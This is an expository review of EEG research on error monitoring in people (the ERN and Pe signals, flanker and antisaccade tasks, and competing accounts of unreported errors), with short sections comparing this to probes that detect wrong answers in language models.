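# Brain and body signals of errors that people do not report, and their use as a precedent for language models

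## Errors, error signals and reports: what is measured

Error monitoring is the process by which people detect their own errors without being told. In laboratory tasks, electrodes on the scalp pick up a voltage change within about a tenth of a second of a key press, and it is larger when the key press is wrong. A slower voltage change follows, and pupil size and heart rate also change. Several research groups have recorded some of these signals after errors that people did not report. They concluded that the brain can register an error without the person being aware of it, but other groups dispute this.

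Researchers have found a similar-looking result in language models, the programs behind chatbots. A simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity can flag an answer as wrong even when the model's text expresses high confidence. Whether the human findings are a useful precedent depends on what is measured in each case.

### One error in a flanker task

Much of this research uses the flanker task, in which a person responds to the middle item of a row (the target) and ignores its neighbours (the flankers). In *Error Awareness Can Occur in the Absence of an Error‐Related Negativity*, Dumsky, Maier and colleagues (2025) used rows of seven letters. Three keys under the left hand stood for two letters each, and the flankers always had a different key from the target. In the row PPPMPPP, for example, the correct response is the key for M, and pressing the key for P is a flanker error.

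Each trial starts with a cross shown for 350 milliseconds (ms), followed by the row of letters. After 133 or 250 ms, a mask of scrambled letter fragments replaces the M. In a third of the trials, the mask is there from the start and people have to guess. The flankers and the mask stay until the person presses a key. The screen then goes black for 700 ms, a question mark appears, and the person presses one of three keys with the right hand to judge the response just given: correct, error, or don't know. This judgement is called error signalling. The task is easy without time pressure, so the experimenters trained people under a deadline. They aimed for an error rate of about 15% by lengthening the deadline by 100 ms after each error and shortening it by 20 ms after each correct response.

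Events in the body can be timed much more finely than events on the screen. *Errors and Action Monitoring* (Vidal, Burle and Hasbroucq, 2020) reviews recordings of such events, including the electrical activity of the thumb muscle that presses the key. In one experiment it cites, errors came on average 314 ms after the stimulus and correct responses 382 ms after it, and people who corrected an error did so 179 ms after making it. The table combines such figures with the trial of Dumsky and colleagues and counts time from the wrong key press. Because the figures come from different tasks, the order of events is more reliable than any single number.

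| Time from the wrong key press | Event |
|---|---|
| about −314 ms | The letters appear |
| −70 ms or earlier | The muscle for the wrong response becomes active |
| about −35 ms | The early brain signal begins |
| 0 ms | The wrong key closes |
| 50 to 100 ms | The early brain signal peaks |
| about 110 ms | The muscle for a correcting response becomes active, if the task allows corrections |
| about 179 ms | The correcting key closes |
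| 200 to 500 ms | The late brain signal |
| 700 ms | The question mark appears |

The early signal starts before the key has closed, and both brain signals are over before anyone asks the person about the error. Pupil size and heart rate also change after errors. Researchers still debate whether these changes cause people to notice the error or result from noticing it, according to Klein, Danielmeier and Ullsperger (2013), in *Editorial for E-Book*.

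### From single trials to an average

The brain signals in the table come from electroencephalography (EEG), the recording of voltage at the scalp. This voltage changes constantly, and the part related to a single key press is small compared with the rest of the brain's activity. Researchers therefore use the event-related potential, which is the average electrical response at the scalp, time-locked to an event such as a key press.

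To measure error signals, Dumsky and colleagues cut out the stretch of EEG from 200 ms before each key press to 600 ms after it. They used the last 100 ms before the press as the zero level and averaged the stretches separately for each kind of response. From each average, they calculated the mean voltage from 0 to 100 ms after the press at five electrodes over the front and middle of the head, and from 200 to 500 ms after it at five electrodes further back.

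Averaging assumes that the response to the event is consistent across trials and that the remaining activity is random with respect to the event (*Single-trial ERP Quantification Using Neural Networks*). If the voltage in trial $i$ at time $t$ is $x_i(t) = s(t) + n_i(t)$, where $s$ is the response and $n_i$ the background, then the average over $N$ trials is $s(t)$ plus a leftover. The typical size of this leftover is $\sigma/\sqrt{N}$, where $\sigma$ is the typical size of the background in one trial and the trials are independent. In *Classifying Response Correctness across Different Task Sets*, errors and correct responses differed by about 10 microvolts on average in the first tenth of a second. If $\sigma$ were 20 microvolts (an invented value), the background would hide that difference in a single trial. The design in *Narcissism Is Associated With Blunted Error‐Related Brain Activity*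 was expected to yield 33 errors, from 304 flanker trials at an error rate of 11%. Averaging over that many errors would reduce the leftover to about 3.5 microvolts, small enough for the difference to be visible.

Averaging loses information about how the signal is spread over the trials. An average of 5 microvolts can come from 40 errors with 5 microvolts each, or from 20 errors with 10 microvolts and 20 with none. The formula above writes $s(t)$ without an $i$ because it assumes the same response in every trial. Fedorov, Levichkina and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of a single trial impact*, object to that assumption for complex, higher-order brain networks, where a response might appear only under particular conditions. They encountered the problem while studying how signals from the internal organs reach the cortex during sleep and waking.

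Differences in timing between trials can also make the average signal smaller. If the signal peaks at 50 ms in one trial and at 90 ms in the next, the average has a lower peak than either trial, even when both peaks are equally tall. *Larger error negativity peak amplitudes for accuracy versus speed instructions* raises this as a possible explanation for why the early signal looks smaller when experimenters ask participants to respond quickly. A smaller average after one type of error can therefore mean weaker signals, fewer trials with a signal, or signals whose timing varies more.

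Errors can sometimes be detected on single trials. *Errare machinale est*, a paper on brain-machine interfaces, describes a flanker study in which a classifier labelled individual responses as right or wrong with 91% accuracy, averaged over seven people. This accuracy should be compared with the error rate, because if people err on 11% of trials, a rule that called every response correct would score 89%.

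### The brain signals and their discovery

In the 1960s, before these recordings were made, the psychologist Patrick Rabbitt gave people fast choice tasks and asked them to correct their own errors. They corrected most of them with no outside signal. As Vidal and colleagues stress, these corrections were faster than even the quickest kind of correct response, in which the same stimulus and key repeat. People therefore could not have been reacting afresh to the display and must have used some internal signal.

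Rabbitt and his co-workers also found that people detected fewer errors when the stimulus was very brief. Yeung and Summerfield (2012), in *Metacognition in human decision-making*, take this as evidence that the brain keeps processing the stimulus after the response. Rabbitt compared the process to a committee that decides before all its members have voted and sees its mistake as the late votes come in.

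Two laboratories discovered the electrical signals about 25 years later. Michael Falkenstein's group in Germany described the early wave in 1991 and named it the error negativity, or Ne. William Gehring's group in the United States described it in 1993 as the error-related negativity. In *The Error-Related Negativity*, a later retrospective, the American group credits neuroimaging, computational modelling and psychiatry with sustaining interest in the wave.

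The error-related negativity (ERN) is a negative wave over the front and middle of the scalp that peaks about 50 to 100 ms after an error. A "larger" ERN is a more negative voltage. Shalgi and Deouell (2013), in *Is there any electrophysiological evidence for subliminal error processing?*, trace it to the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, as does most of the literature. Vidal and colleagues cite recordings from electrodes inside the brain that point to the supplementary motor area instead. Researchers also disagree about whether the wave reflects a mismatch between the intended and actual response, a conflict between two responses, or an outcome worse than expected.

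Correct responses also produce a negative wave, called the correct-related negativity. It is smaller than the wave after errors but occurs at the same moment and over the same part of the scalp. Vidal and colleagues say that early recordings missed it because larger activity from elsewhere in the brain covered it, and that it appeared once researchers used methods that separate overlapping sources. They regard the two waves as the same response at different strengths. As evidence, they cite partial errors, in which the muscle for the wrong response twitches too weakly to press the key and the right response follows. The wave after a partial error is usually intermediate in size.

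Some negativity follows every response, so its presence after an unreported error is not evidence of an ERN. A claim such as "unreported errors produce an ERN" requires that the negativity be larger after those errors than after correct responses.

The error positivity (Pe) is a slower positive wave over the back and middle of the scalp, about 200 to 500 ms after an error. Falkenstein's 1991 paper described it alongside the earlier ERN. Shalgi and Deouell describe the Pe as absent after correct responses. Most researchers link it more closely to awareness of the error than they do the ERN.

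### Slips and mistakes

People cannot catch every error they make. Shalgi and Deouell use the psychologist James Reason's distinction between slips and mistakes. A slip is an error a person makes despite having the information needed to respond correctly, such as a typing error in a familiar word. A mistake is an error a person makes because that information is missing, such as a wrong guess at the spelling of a new word. In the laboratory, pressing too soon produces slips, while blinking when the stimulus appears produces mistakes. Shalgi and Deouell argue that a person can in principle detect every slip, but that the missing information that causes a mistake also makes it harder to detect.

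The task largely determines which kind of error an experiment collects. Yeung and Summerfield observe that people usually notice their errors in simple tasks done under time pressure. When stimuli are faint or ambiguous, people are unsure whether they were right and rarely certain that they were wrong. A missing brain signal after an unreported error may therefore mean only that the person never saw the target properly.

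Language models raise the same issue. A model that gives a wrong date may give the right one when the question is worded differently, in which case the error resembles a slip. Or the date may never have appeared in its training text, and then the model contains nothing that conflicts with the wrong answer.

### What counts as awareness

In these experiments, "awareness" of an error means that the person reports it shortly afterwards. Klein, Ullsperger and Danielmeier (2013), in *Assessing error awareness without relying on introspective judgment?*, point out that every study in the field asks people to signal their errors, and that experimenters can sort errors into "aware" and "unaware" only by using this signal.

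Studies collect reports of errors in different ways. Maier, Di Gregorio and colleagues (2015), in *Impaired rapid error monitoring but intact error signaling*, had Italian speakers say "giusto" (correct) or "sbagliato" (wrong) when a question mark appeared 500 ms after the key press. Other studies give people a button to press only when they notice an error. Kirschner, Humann and colleagues (2020), in *Neural and behavioral traces of error awareness*, warn that such a button biases people towards not reporting, especially when the next trial follows quickly, because doing nothing counts as "no error". They instead required a judgement after every trial, within 1,200 ms.

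A person may notice an error and forget it before being asked, or half notice it and decide that it isn't worth reporting. Both errors are then counted as "unaware". People differ in how much evidence they require before they report an error, and the instructions can change how much they require. The term *unreported error* is safer than "unaware error" because it describes only what the experimenter observed.

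The central difficulty of the human research is that unreported errors can include ones people noticed, and averaging hides the mix. Suppose that people noticed half of their unreported errors but let them pass, and these produced a full-sized ERN, while the other half went unnoticed and produced no extra signal. The average would show a half-sized ERN for "unaware" errors, even though none of the unnoticed errors produced one.

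### Measures for language models

Suppose that someone asks a language model for the capital of Australia, and it writes "Sydney, 95% sure". Three different numbers are now available.

- **Stated confidence** is the probability or rating of correctness that the model writes in its answer, here 95%.
- **Token probability** is the probability that the model assigns to the words or word pieces it produces. It might have given "Sydney" 0.6 and "Canberra" 0.3 as the next word.
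- **A probe** is a simple classifier, usually linear, that a researcher trains to read a property from the model's internal activity, meaning the numbers that the model computes on the way from question to answer. Here the property would be whether the answer is wrong, and the probe might return 0.8.

These numbers need not agree. Researchers often use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well any of them separates wrong answers from right ones. The AUROC is the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

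Suppose wrong answers are the positive cases, and a probe scores two wrong answers 0.9 and 0.4 and three right answers 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. This gives six pairs of one wrong and one right answer. The wrong answer scored 0.9 ranks above all three right answers. The one scored 0.4 ranks above the right answers scored 0.3 and 0.1 but below the one scored 0.6. The probe ranks five of the six pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

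Because AUROC compares pairs, a rule that calls everything correct scores 0.5 however rare errors are, which avoids the problem with the 91% accuracy above. A model that writes "95% sure" after every answer also scores 0.5 for its stated confidence, since every pair is a tie. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a model whose stated confidence is always 20 points too high can still have an excellent AUROC. It also doesn't determine the score at which to raise an alarm.

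### Present, used, reported

The measurements described so far relate to three separate questions, and much of the confusion about errors "without awareness" comes from using evidence about one question to answer another.

Error information is present if some measurement of the brain or the model differs between errors and correct responses. An error-related negativity (ERN) larger than the correct-related negativity is evidence of this, and so is a probe with an AUROC well above 0.5. But researchers average the brain recordings across trials and train the probe themselves, and neither procedure shows that anything else in the brain or the model uses this information.

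Evidence that an error signal is used has to come from later behaviour. A person may correct the response, or slow down on the next trial, which Rabbitt also observed. A language model might revise its answer or decline to give one. Such behaviour shows that the signal is used only if it depends on that signal, and a person who corrects an error may be relying on other information.

For people, reporting an error means error signalling, and for a language model it means what the model writes, including its stated confidence. An error signal can be used to correct an error without being reported. According to *Detecting and correcting partial errors*, people in Rabbitt's studies corrected most of their errors but consciously reported fewer corrections than they made.

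## How the early error signal arises

Since the error-related negativity (ERN) begins before the wrong key press registers, the brain must compute it from information available by then. The three main accounts of the signal each describe a different computation, based on mismatch, conflict, or an outcome worse than predicted.

### Mismatch

According to the oldest account, the ERN arises when the brain compares a copy of the command it sends to the muscles with the response that the stimulus calls for. The required response becomes clearer as the brain continues to process the stimulus. If the command and the required response differ, the comparison produces an error signal.

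*The Neural Basis of Error Detection* (Yeung, Botvinick and Cohen, 2004) describes this as a common view whose supporters disagree about the details. Some think the ERN reflects the comparison itself, while others think it reflects the arrival of the comparison's result at a system that corrects errors. They also disagree about whether the comparison uses the final result of processing the stimulus or whatever result is available when the person responds.

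The account predicts a larger signal when the response is further from the correct one. Holroyd and Coles (2002), in *The Neural Basis of Human Error Processing*, cite an experiment in which people chose among four keys, using two fingers of each hand. People could respond with the wrong hand, the wrong finger or both, and the ERN was largest when both were wrong.

### Response conflict

The conflict account does without an explicit comparison. Botvinick, Braver and colleagues (2001), in *Conflict Monitoring and Cognitive Control*, proposed that the brain judges how much control a task needs partly by monitoring for conflicts in processing. Yeung and colleagues used this idea to explain the ERN. The inputs are the current activities of the possible responses, and the output is a number that is high when incompatible responses are active together:

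$$\text{Conflict} = -\sum_i \sum_j a_i a_j w_{ij}$$

$a_i$ is the activity of response $i$, and $w_{ij}$ is the strength of the connection between responses $i$ and $j$. Competing responses inhibit each other, so $w_{ij}$ is negative and the minus sign makes the conflict positive. With two responses, the sum counts the pair twice, so conflict is $-2w \cdot a_{\text{wrong}} \cdot a_{\text{correct}}$. The model sets conflict to zero when either response is inhibited, meaning its activity is below zero. *Error‐Related Brain Activity Indicates Immediate Auto‐Cancellation of Action Slips* (Pfister, Foerster and colleagues, 2025) uses $w = -3$ in its version of the model, so conflict is six times the product of the two activities.

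Suppose a person sees the row PPPMPPP in the flanker task. The six Ps activate the wrong response, and the person presses the wrong key before the brain has fully processed the M. Processing continues after the key press, and the correct response becomes as active as the wrong one. The activity values below are invented, but the conflict values are calculated from them using the formula.

| Time after the wrong response | Activity of wrong response | Activity of correct response | Conflict |
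|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 48 ms | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 80 ms | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| 112 ms | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| 160 ms | −0.05 | 0.50 | 0 |

Conflict peaks when the correct and wrong responses are both fairly active. It is low before then because the correct response is barely active, and low afterward because the correct response has suppressed the wrong one.

Yeung and colleagues simulated this process over 10,000 trials in a small network with random noise. The difference in conflict between errors and correct responses emerged around the time of the response and peaked 80 ms later, much like the real ERN. After a correct response, further processing only strengthened that response, so nearly all the conflict on correct trials came before the response.

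Critics had argued that if the ERN reflects conflict, a similar wave should follow correct responses to rows with conflicting flankers, but they had not found one. In the simulation, this timing accounts for the missing wave, because the conflict on those trials is over by the time of the response. Yeung and colleagues argued that this conflict appears instead as the N2, a negative wave before the response, and they report an experiment that confirmed their predictions about the N2.

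Errors produce a larger ERN when the flankers match the target than when they conflict with it. This result had seemed to contradict the account, but the simulation also reproduced it. Matching flankers help activate the correct response after the error, which increases response conflict.

### An outcome worse than predicted

Holroyd and Coles start from reinforcement learning, in which a person or program learns from rewards and penalties. Their account uses a prediction error, which in its standard form is:

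$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

$V(s)$ is the reward expected before an event, $V(s')$ is the reward expected after it, and $r$ is any reward received at that moment. The factor $\gamma$ discounts later rewards and can be set to 1 for a trial this short. The inputs are the stimulus, the response and any feedback. The output, $\delta$, is negative when things turn out worse than expected.

Dopamine neurons in the midbrain behave much like this formula. In monkeys, they fire less when an expected reward fails to arrive. Holroyd and Coles propose that an error causes a similar dip in dopamine, which releases cells in the anterior cingulate cortex from inhibition and so produces the ERN. In their model, the dopamine signal also trains that region to choose among several systems that compete to control movement.

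According to this account, an error should produce a larger ERN when the person had good reason to expect success. Suppose a correct response is worth +1 and an error −1. If a person responds correctly with probability $p$, the expected value is $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$. Pressing the wrong key lowers it to −1, a change of $\delta = -1 - (2p - 1) = -2p$.

Holroyd and Coles measured the ERN in 15 people doing a flanker task in which one target letter appeared on 80% of trials and the other on 20%. The table compares this calculation with their full simulation and their recordings. It leaves out the easiest condition, which produced too few errors to analyse.

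| Stimulus | Accuracy | $-2p$ | Simulated ERN | Measured ERN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent target, conflicting flankers | 93.9% | −1.88 | −1.83 | −9.2 microvolts |
| Rare target, matching flankers | 60.8% | −1.22 | −1.16 | −4.5 microvolts |
| Rare target, conflicting flankers | 31.4% | −0.63 | −0.60 | −3.3 microvolts |

The measured signals fell in the order the simulation predicted, although the difference between the two rare conditions was not statistically reliable. Holroyd and Coles first predicted a different pattern and built this simulation after seeing the data, which makes the fit weaker evidence. Yeung and colleagues report that their conflict model can also reproduce the effect of stimulus frequency.

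### Why the signal needs the correct response

All three accounts require the brain to have some information about the correct response. The brain can detect a mismatch only if it can compare the actual response with the correct one. Conflict arises after an error only if the correct response becomes active. A key press can lower the expected reward only if the person has learned that this key is wrong for this stimulus. The ERN should therefore appear after slips, where the brain had this information, and shrink or disappear after mistakes, where it did not.

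Holroyd and Coles tested a version of this prediction with a learning task. Each block had 300 trials and six new pictures, and people had to learn by trial and error which of two keys to press for each picture. For two pictures, one key always won a cent and the other always lost one. For two others, wins and losses were random. People saw a picture of a carrot or a lettuce that indicated whether they had won or lost.

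When people could learn the rule, the voltage difference between losing and winning trials averaged −6.4 microvolts after the key press and −1.5 microvolts after the feedback. When the outcome was random, the averages were −0.4 and −4.1 microvolts. The near-zero difference after the key press in random trials is a weak test, because nothing about the key press could have predicted the outcome.

When the rule was learnable, the error signal moved from the feedback to the response as people learned which response was correct. The wave after the key press was larger than the wave after the feedback by 2.1 microvolts over the first ten trials and by 7.8 microvolts over the last ten.

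Missing information can also affect the signal after correct responses. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* (2026) cites an experiment by Scheffers and Coles in which correct responses produced more negativity when people were unsure of them. The mismatch account can explain this, since a poor representation of the correct response may fail to match even a correct key press. Uncertainty could therefore weaken the signal after errors and strengthen it after correct responses, making the two look alike. A later section covers experiments that test the role of missing information more directly by hiding the target behind a mask.

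### Why the signal can start so early

The ERN starts at about the time the muscles of the responding hand become active, according to Holroyd and Coles. The finger has hardly moved by then, so the brain cannot be relying on the feel or sight of the key press. None of the three accounts requires this feedback. The motor command and the activity of the competing responses both exist before the movement, and in the reinforcement-learning account, choosing a response is enough to change the expected outcome.

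The fast corrections that Rabbitt's group observed support the same conclusion. Yeung and colleagues note that people often made the correct response within 20 ms of the error, so the brain must have begun preparing the correct response before the error was complete.

When people cannot tell from their own response whether they were right, the signal comes only after feedback. In the random condition of the learning task, a similar negative wave peaked about 250 ms after the feedback appeared.

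### The source in the brain

Kirschner and colleagues place the likely source of the ERN in the posterior medial frontal cortex, which includes parts of the anterior cingulate cortex and the neighbouring supplementary motor area.

Much of the evidence for the signal's location comes from dipole modelling, which calculates what small source of current inside the head would best reproduce the voltages at the scalp. Holroyd and Coles cite dipole studies that point to the anterior cingulate cortex for errors made with the hands and with the feet, and for negative feedback that people see, hear or feel. However, different combinations of sources can produce the same pattern at the scalp, so dipole modelling cannot settle the location by itself.

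Electrodes in monkeys have recorded error-related activity in the anterior cingulate cortex. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen, also shows activity there when people make errors. *Anterior Cingulate Cortex, Error Detection, and the Online Monitoring of Performance* (Carter, Braver and colleagues, 1998) used fMRI to test whether the region detects errors. Yeung and colleagues cite it among several studies in which the region was also active on correct trials with competing responses, a finding that led to the conflict account. But blood oxygen changes over seconds, so fMRI cannot show that this activity occurs in the first tenth of a second after an error.

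Yeung and colleagues also use anatomy to argue against the supplementary motor area as the source of the signal. Cells in the cingulate sulcus, a fold in the anterior cingulate region, are oriented so that their currents would produce a negative voltage over the front and middle of the scalp, while cells of the supplementary motor area on the brain's inner surface are not. But Vidal and colleagues cite recordings from inside the human brain that point to the supplementary motor area, and *Motor oscillations reveal new correlates of error processing in the human brain* (2024) names both regions as likely sources. The evidence therefore supports the broader area that includes both regions better than it supports either one alone.

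### Evidence that separates the accounts

The most direct challenge to the conflict account comes from Burle, Roger and colleagues (2008), in *Error Negativity Does Not Reflect Conflict*. They sorted trials by how long the wrong and correct responses were active at the same time. More overlap produced more conflict in their simulations, but it went with a smaller ERN in the EEG recordings. *Self-Monitoring in Speaking* (2020) cites a similar result from bilingual people naming pictures.

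A defender could reply that muscle recordings miss weak activity in the brain. Similarly, the network described by Yeung and colleagues produces a simulated ERN even when the correct response never becomes strong enough to cause a movement. This reply explains why an ERN can occur without visible overlap, but not why the ERN should shrink as overlap grows. However, Yeung and colleagues also cite a study that points the other way. The ERN was larger when people corrected their errors quickly, and a quick correction should usually mean more overlap.

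The correct-related negativity, a negative wave that follows correct responses, is another problem for the conflict account. Yeung and colleagues acknowledge that their network cannot explain it, because the network produces almost no conflict after correct responses. They suggest that the wave may reflect an evaluation of the response's timing, or activity left over from the stimulus. Roger, Bénar and colleagues, in *Rostral Cingulate Zone and correct response monitoring*, instead report evidence that this wave and the ERN are the same activity, a view that Vidal and colleagues share. If they are right, a full account of the ERN has to explain both waves.

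The wave that follows feedback favours the reinforcement learning account. When a person learns of an error from feedback, such as a picture of a lettuce, no responses are obviously competing at that moment, but the outcome is worse than expected. Yeung and colleagues limit their main account to the wave that directly follows an incorrect response, so the strength of the argument from feedback depends on whether the two waves are the same signal.

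Pfister and colleagues measured how long 30 people held down each key in a letter task and found a pattern that neither the conflict account nor the reinforcement-learning account predicts. People held the key for 120 ms on average when they made an error and 142 ms when they responded correctly. Errors with a short key press had a larger ERN than errors with a long one (−4.2 against −1.2 microvolts), and it peaked earlier (52 against 75 ms).

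The researchers then separated the part of the signal tied to pressing the key from the part tied to releasing it. Errors and correct responses differed by about 10.2 microvolts in the key-press part and 1.5 in the key-release part. A conflict model produced the key-press part but not the key-release part. Reinforcement learning doesn't explain the key-release part either, because releasing the key gives no new information about the outcome.

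Pfister and colleagues conclude that the ERN partly reflects an active attempt to cancel the wrong movement. *Basics for sensorimotor information processing* (2015) describes muscle recordings that fit this idea. Bursts of muscle activity start the same way for errors and correct responses but end up smaller for errors, as if the brain were stopping the movement partway through. However, the part of the ERN tied to key release is small, and the link with key-press length is a correlation. Detecting an error quickly could produce both a larger ERN and an earlier release, even if the ERN played no part in the cancellation.

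Recent work has not settled the dispute. *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination* (Curley, Rhodes and colleagues, 2026) treats the ERN as evidence about response conflict. *Altered Reward Processing in Obsessive–Compulsive Disorder* (2025) found a larger ERN when people chose the option they had learned to expect less reward from, as reinforcement learning predicts. *Right but Still Lousy* (Löschner and Steinhauser, 2025) concludes that the ERN mainly reflects an evaluation of whether the preceding response was correct, which fits the mismatch account well. The scalp signal may combine several processes, so more than one account could be partly right.

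### Why none of the accounts requires awareness

The computations in all three accounts are simple. Yeung and colleagues' network has about a dozen units, none of which represents the thought "that was wrong". They found that the network could detect errors from post-response conflict alone, about as reliably as people had in earlier experiments. The comparison in the mismatch account and the subtraction in the reinforcement-learning account don't need awareness either.

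Reporting an error is slower than correcting it and easier to disrupt. Yeung and colleagues describe a study by Rabbitt in which young adults had a second to signal each error before the next stimulus. They signalled 79% of their errors and took about 700 ms to do so, whereas correcting an error took about 250 ms. When the next stimulus came 150 ms after the error, they signalled only 56%. An early error signal could therefore occur even when reporting fails. But even if the computation behind this signal can run without awareness, awareness might always accompany it in practice. Testing this requires recordings of the ERN after unreported errors.

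## Early signals after errors that people do not report

To record the ERN after unreported errors, researchers need a task in which people often make errors without noticing. Ordinary key-press tasks produce few of these errors, so Nieuwenhuis, Ridderinkhof and colleagues used eye movements instead in *Error-related brain potentials are differentially related to awareness of response errors* (2001). The ERN was about the same size whether or not people reported the error.

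Shalgi and Deouell write that for the next decade the "prevailing dogma" was that the brain registers errors the person is unaware of. They say the result was striking because it implied that the brain can recognise a stimulus, select a response and compare it with the one actually made, all without the person noticing that anything went wrong. Yet a popular theory holds that conscious thought exists to deal with unexpected situations, and errors are a prime example.

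Earlier studies had indirectly suggested the same thing. Nieuwenhuis and colleagues cite an experiment in which partial errors, where the wrong muscle twitches but the person presses the right key, produced an ERN but no Pe. They also cite a study of people highly susceptible to hypnosis, in whom hypnosis nearly eliminated the Pe but left the ERN unchanged. Neither study sorted errors by whether people had noticed them.

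### Looking the wrong way

The eyes tend to make a quick, automatic jump, called a saccade, towards anything that appears suddenly. In an antisaccade task, people have to resist this and look the other way. They often fail, and when asked straight afterwards, they often don't know that they failed.

In the experiment by Nieuwenhuis and colleagues, 15 students looked at a dot surrounded by four square outlines. The dot disappeared, and 200 ms later a white circle flashed in one of the squares for 117 ms. The students had to look at the opposite square as fast as they could. One second after the circle appeared, a cross marked the correct square, and they pressed the space bar only if they thought they had looked towards the circle. An eye tracker recorded where they looked.

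On half the trials, the outline of the correct square thickened briefly just before the circle appeared. This hint increased errors, for reasons the researchers could not fully explain, and most errors of both kinds came from these trials.

| | Correct | Reported errors | Unreported errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of trials | 79.9% | 7.4% | 11.2% |
| Time from circle to eye movement | 323 ms | 194 ms | 200 ms |
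| Size of eye movement | 9.8° | 8.7° | 7.8° |
| Time from error to correction | – | 314 ms | 200 ms |

The students did not report about 60% of their errors. They rarely reported an error after a correct eye movement (1.5% of trials), so they were not pressing the space bar at random. They corrected about 97% of all errors by looking at the right square afterwards.

Eye movements produce large voltages that interfere with EEG. The researchers averaged leftward and rightward movements together, which made these voltages nearly cancel. Errors also came much sooner after the circle than correct movements did, so the brain's response to the circle would have overlapped differently with errors and with correct movements. The researchers therefore compared errors only with the fastest tenth of correct trials.

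Reported and unreported errors both produced a clear negative wave that peaked about 80 ms after the eyes began to move. Its size did not differ reliably between the two (F(1,14) = 1.3, p = .28). The Pe was much larger after reported errors (F(1,14) = 14.7, p < .003). Some of it remained after unreported errors, perhaps because the students half noticed some of them and decided not to report them.

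### The role of missing information

An earlier flanker study, published by Scheffers and Coles in 2000, had found the opposite. People identified the letter H or S in poor contrast, then rated their response on a five-point scale from "sure incorrect" to "sure correct". As Nieuwenhuis and colleagues describe it, the size of the ERN followed the rating, whether or not the response was correct. Errors rated "sure correct" produced only a small ERN, while correct responses rated "sure incorrect" produced a large one.

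Poor vision could explain this result even if the ERN doesn't depend on awareness. If the screen shows an S but a person sees an H and presses the key for H, the key matches what they saw, so the brain has no mismatch to detect and the person has no reason to report an error. If the person again sees the S as an H but presses the key for S by accident, the response is correct but doesn't match what they saw, so it produces an ERN and a rating of "incorrect". In both cases, the ERN and the rating agree because they depend on the same faulty perception, so neither needs to cause the other.

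The antisaccade task avoids this problem. The quick corrections show that the brain had registered where the eyes should have gone, even when people did not report the error. It also had information about the actual movement, since it had issued the command. The unreported errors were therefore slips, and an unclear stimulus could not have explained a smaller ERN after them.

The corrections are weaker evidence that the brain *used* an error signal. After an unreported error, the eyes started towards the correct square about 400 ms after the circle appeared, only about 80 ms later than on a normal correct trial. This movement might be a reaction to the error, or it might be the movement the person had originally planned, made late.

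Unreported errors were also smaller than reported ones, and people corrected them sooner. But the sizes and correction times of the two kinds overlapped heavily, so Nieuwenhuis and colleagues doubt that the unreported errors were simply too small or too brief to notice. They describe another proposal, that awareness depends on where attention goes. Under this proposal, if attention moves straight to the correct square while the eyes jump to the wrong one, the person experiences a correct eye movement.

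Several earlier studies found that larger errors produce a larger ERN. If that applies here, the unreported errors should have produced a slightly smaller ERN because they were smaller, which makes their full-sized ERN more impressive.

### Repeating the result with eyes and hands

Endrass, Reuter and Kathmann (2007), in *ERP correlates of conscious error recognition*, also found no difference in the ERN between reported and unreported errors in an antisaccade task. The result still had to be tested for hand movements.

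*The role of cingulate cortex in the detection of errors* (O'Connell, Dockree and colleagues, 2007) used a go/no-go task, in which people respond to most stimuli but must hold back on a few. People pressed a button for each colour word, such as "red", unless it was the same as the previous word or appeared in a different colour from the one it named. If they pressed by mistake, they were supposed to report it by pressing a second button on the next trial. They reported about 76% of their errors.

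Only 12 of the 19 participants made enough errors of both kinds for the EEG analysis. The researchers discarded an unreported error if the participant pressed the second button within the next three trials, which removed some errors that participants noticed but reported late.

| | Reported errors | Unreported errors | Correct presses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERN | −2.7 microvolts | −2.9 microvolts | −1.9 microvolts |
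| Pe | 4.9 microvolts | 0.5 microvolts | 0.14 microvolts |

Signals after unreported errors resembled those after reported errors in the first tenth of a second, but a few hundred milliseconds later they resembled those after correct presses.

The ERN result is less secure than the Pe result. Errors differed from correct presses by only about 1 microvolt, so a difference between two kinds of error would be hard to detect. Some of the extra negativity after errors could also be a response to the stimulus, because in a go/no-go task errors follow the rare stimuli and correct presses follow the common ones.

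The same caution applies to *Cascade of Neural Events Leading from Error Commission to Subsequent Awareness* (2011), which used EEG to estimate which brain areas were active after errors in this kind of task. After reported errors, activity peaked in a motor area of the cingulate cortex at about 100 ms, then rose in the insula (a region folded beneath the side of the brain) at about 320 ms and in the orbitofrontal cortex, above the eyes, at about 670 ms. Unreported errors also produced more orbitofrontal activity than correct presses at that late stage. If this activity reflects the error, the brain still held information about the error more than half a second later, even though the person did not report it.

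A larger EEG study, *Brain signatures of error awareness during cognitive tasks*, sorted errors by whether people were aware of them, uncertain or unaware. The sample was about 78 people, judging by its statistical tests. The ERN did not differ significantly between the three types of error, but the Pe did. Between 400 and 500 ms after the error, the Pe was largest for errors that people were sure they had made.

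### The same eye-movement task, with the opposite result

Wessel, Danielmeier and Ullsperger (2011) expected the same result in *Error Awareness Revisited*. They used an antisaccade task mainly to compare heart rate and pupil size after reported and unreported errors, but they also recorded EEG. To their surprise, the ERN was larger after reported errors than after unreported ones. The negative wave after unreported errors did not differ reliably from the one after correct movements.

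Unlike the original task, theirs had two squares instead of four, used much slower trials, and required people to judge every trial as right or wrong. To find out whether the layout and timing explained the result, they ran a second experiment with 17 new participants that closely matched the original in both. The ERN was again larger after reported errors.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
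| People analysed | 17 | 17 |
| Reported errors | 14% of trials | 11.4% of trials |
| Unreported errors | 8.5% of trials | 5.3% of trials |
| Reported errors corrected | 81% | 71% |
| Unreported errors corrected | 88% | 87% |

People corrected most of their unreported errors in both experiments, so missing information about the required response can't easily explain the smaller signal, although it can in the study by Scheffers and Coles.

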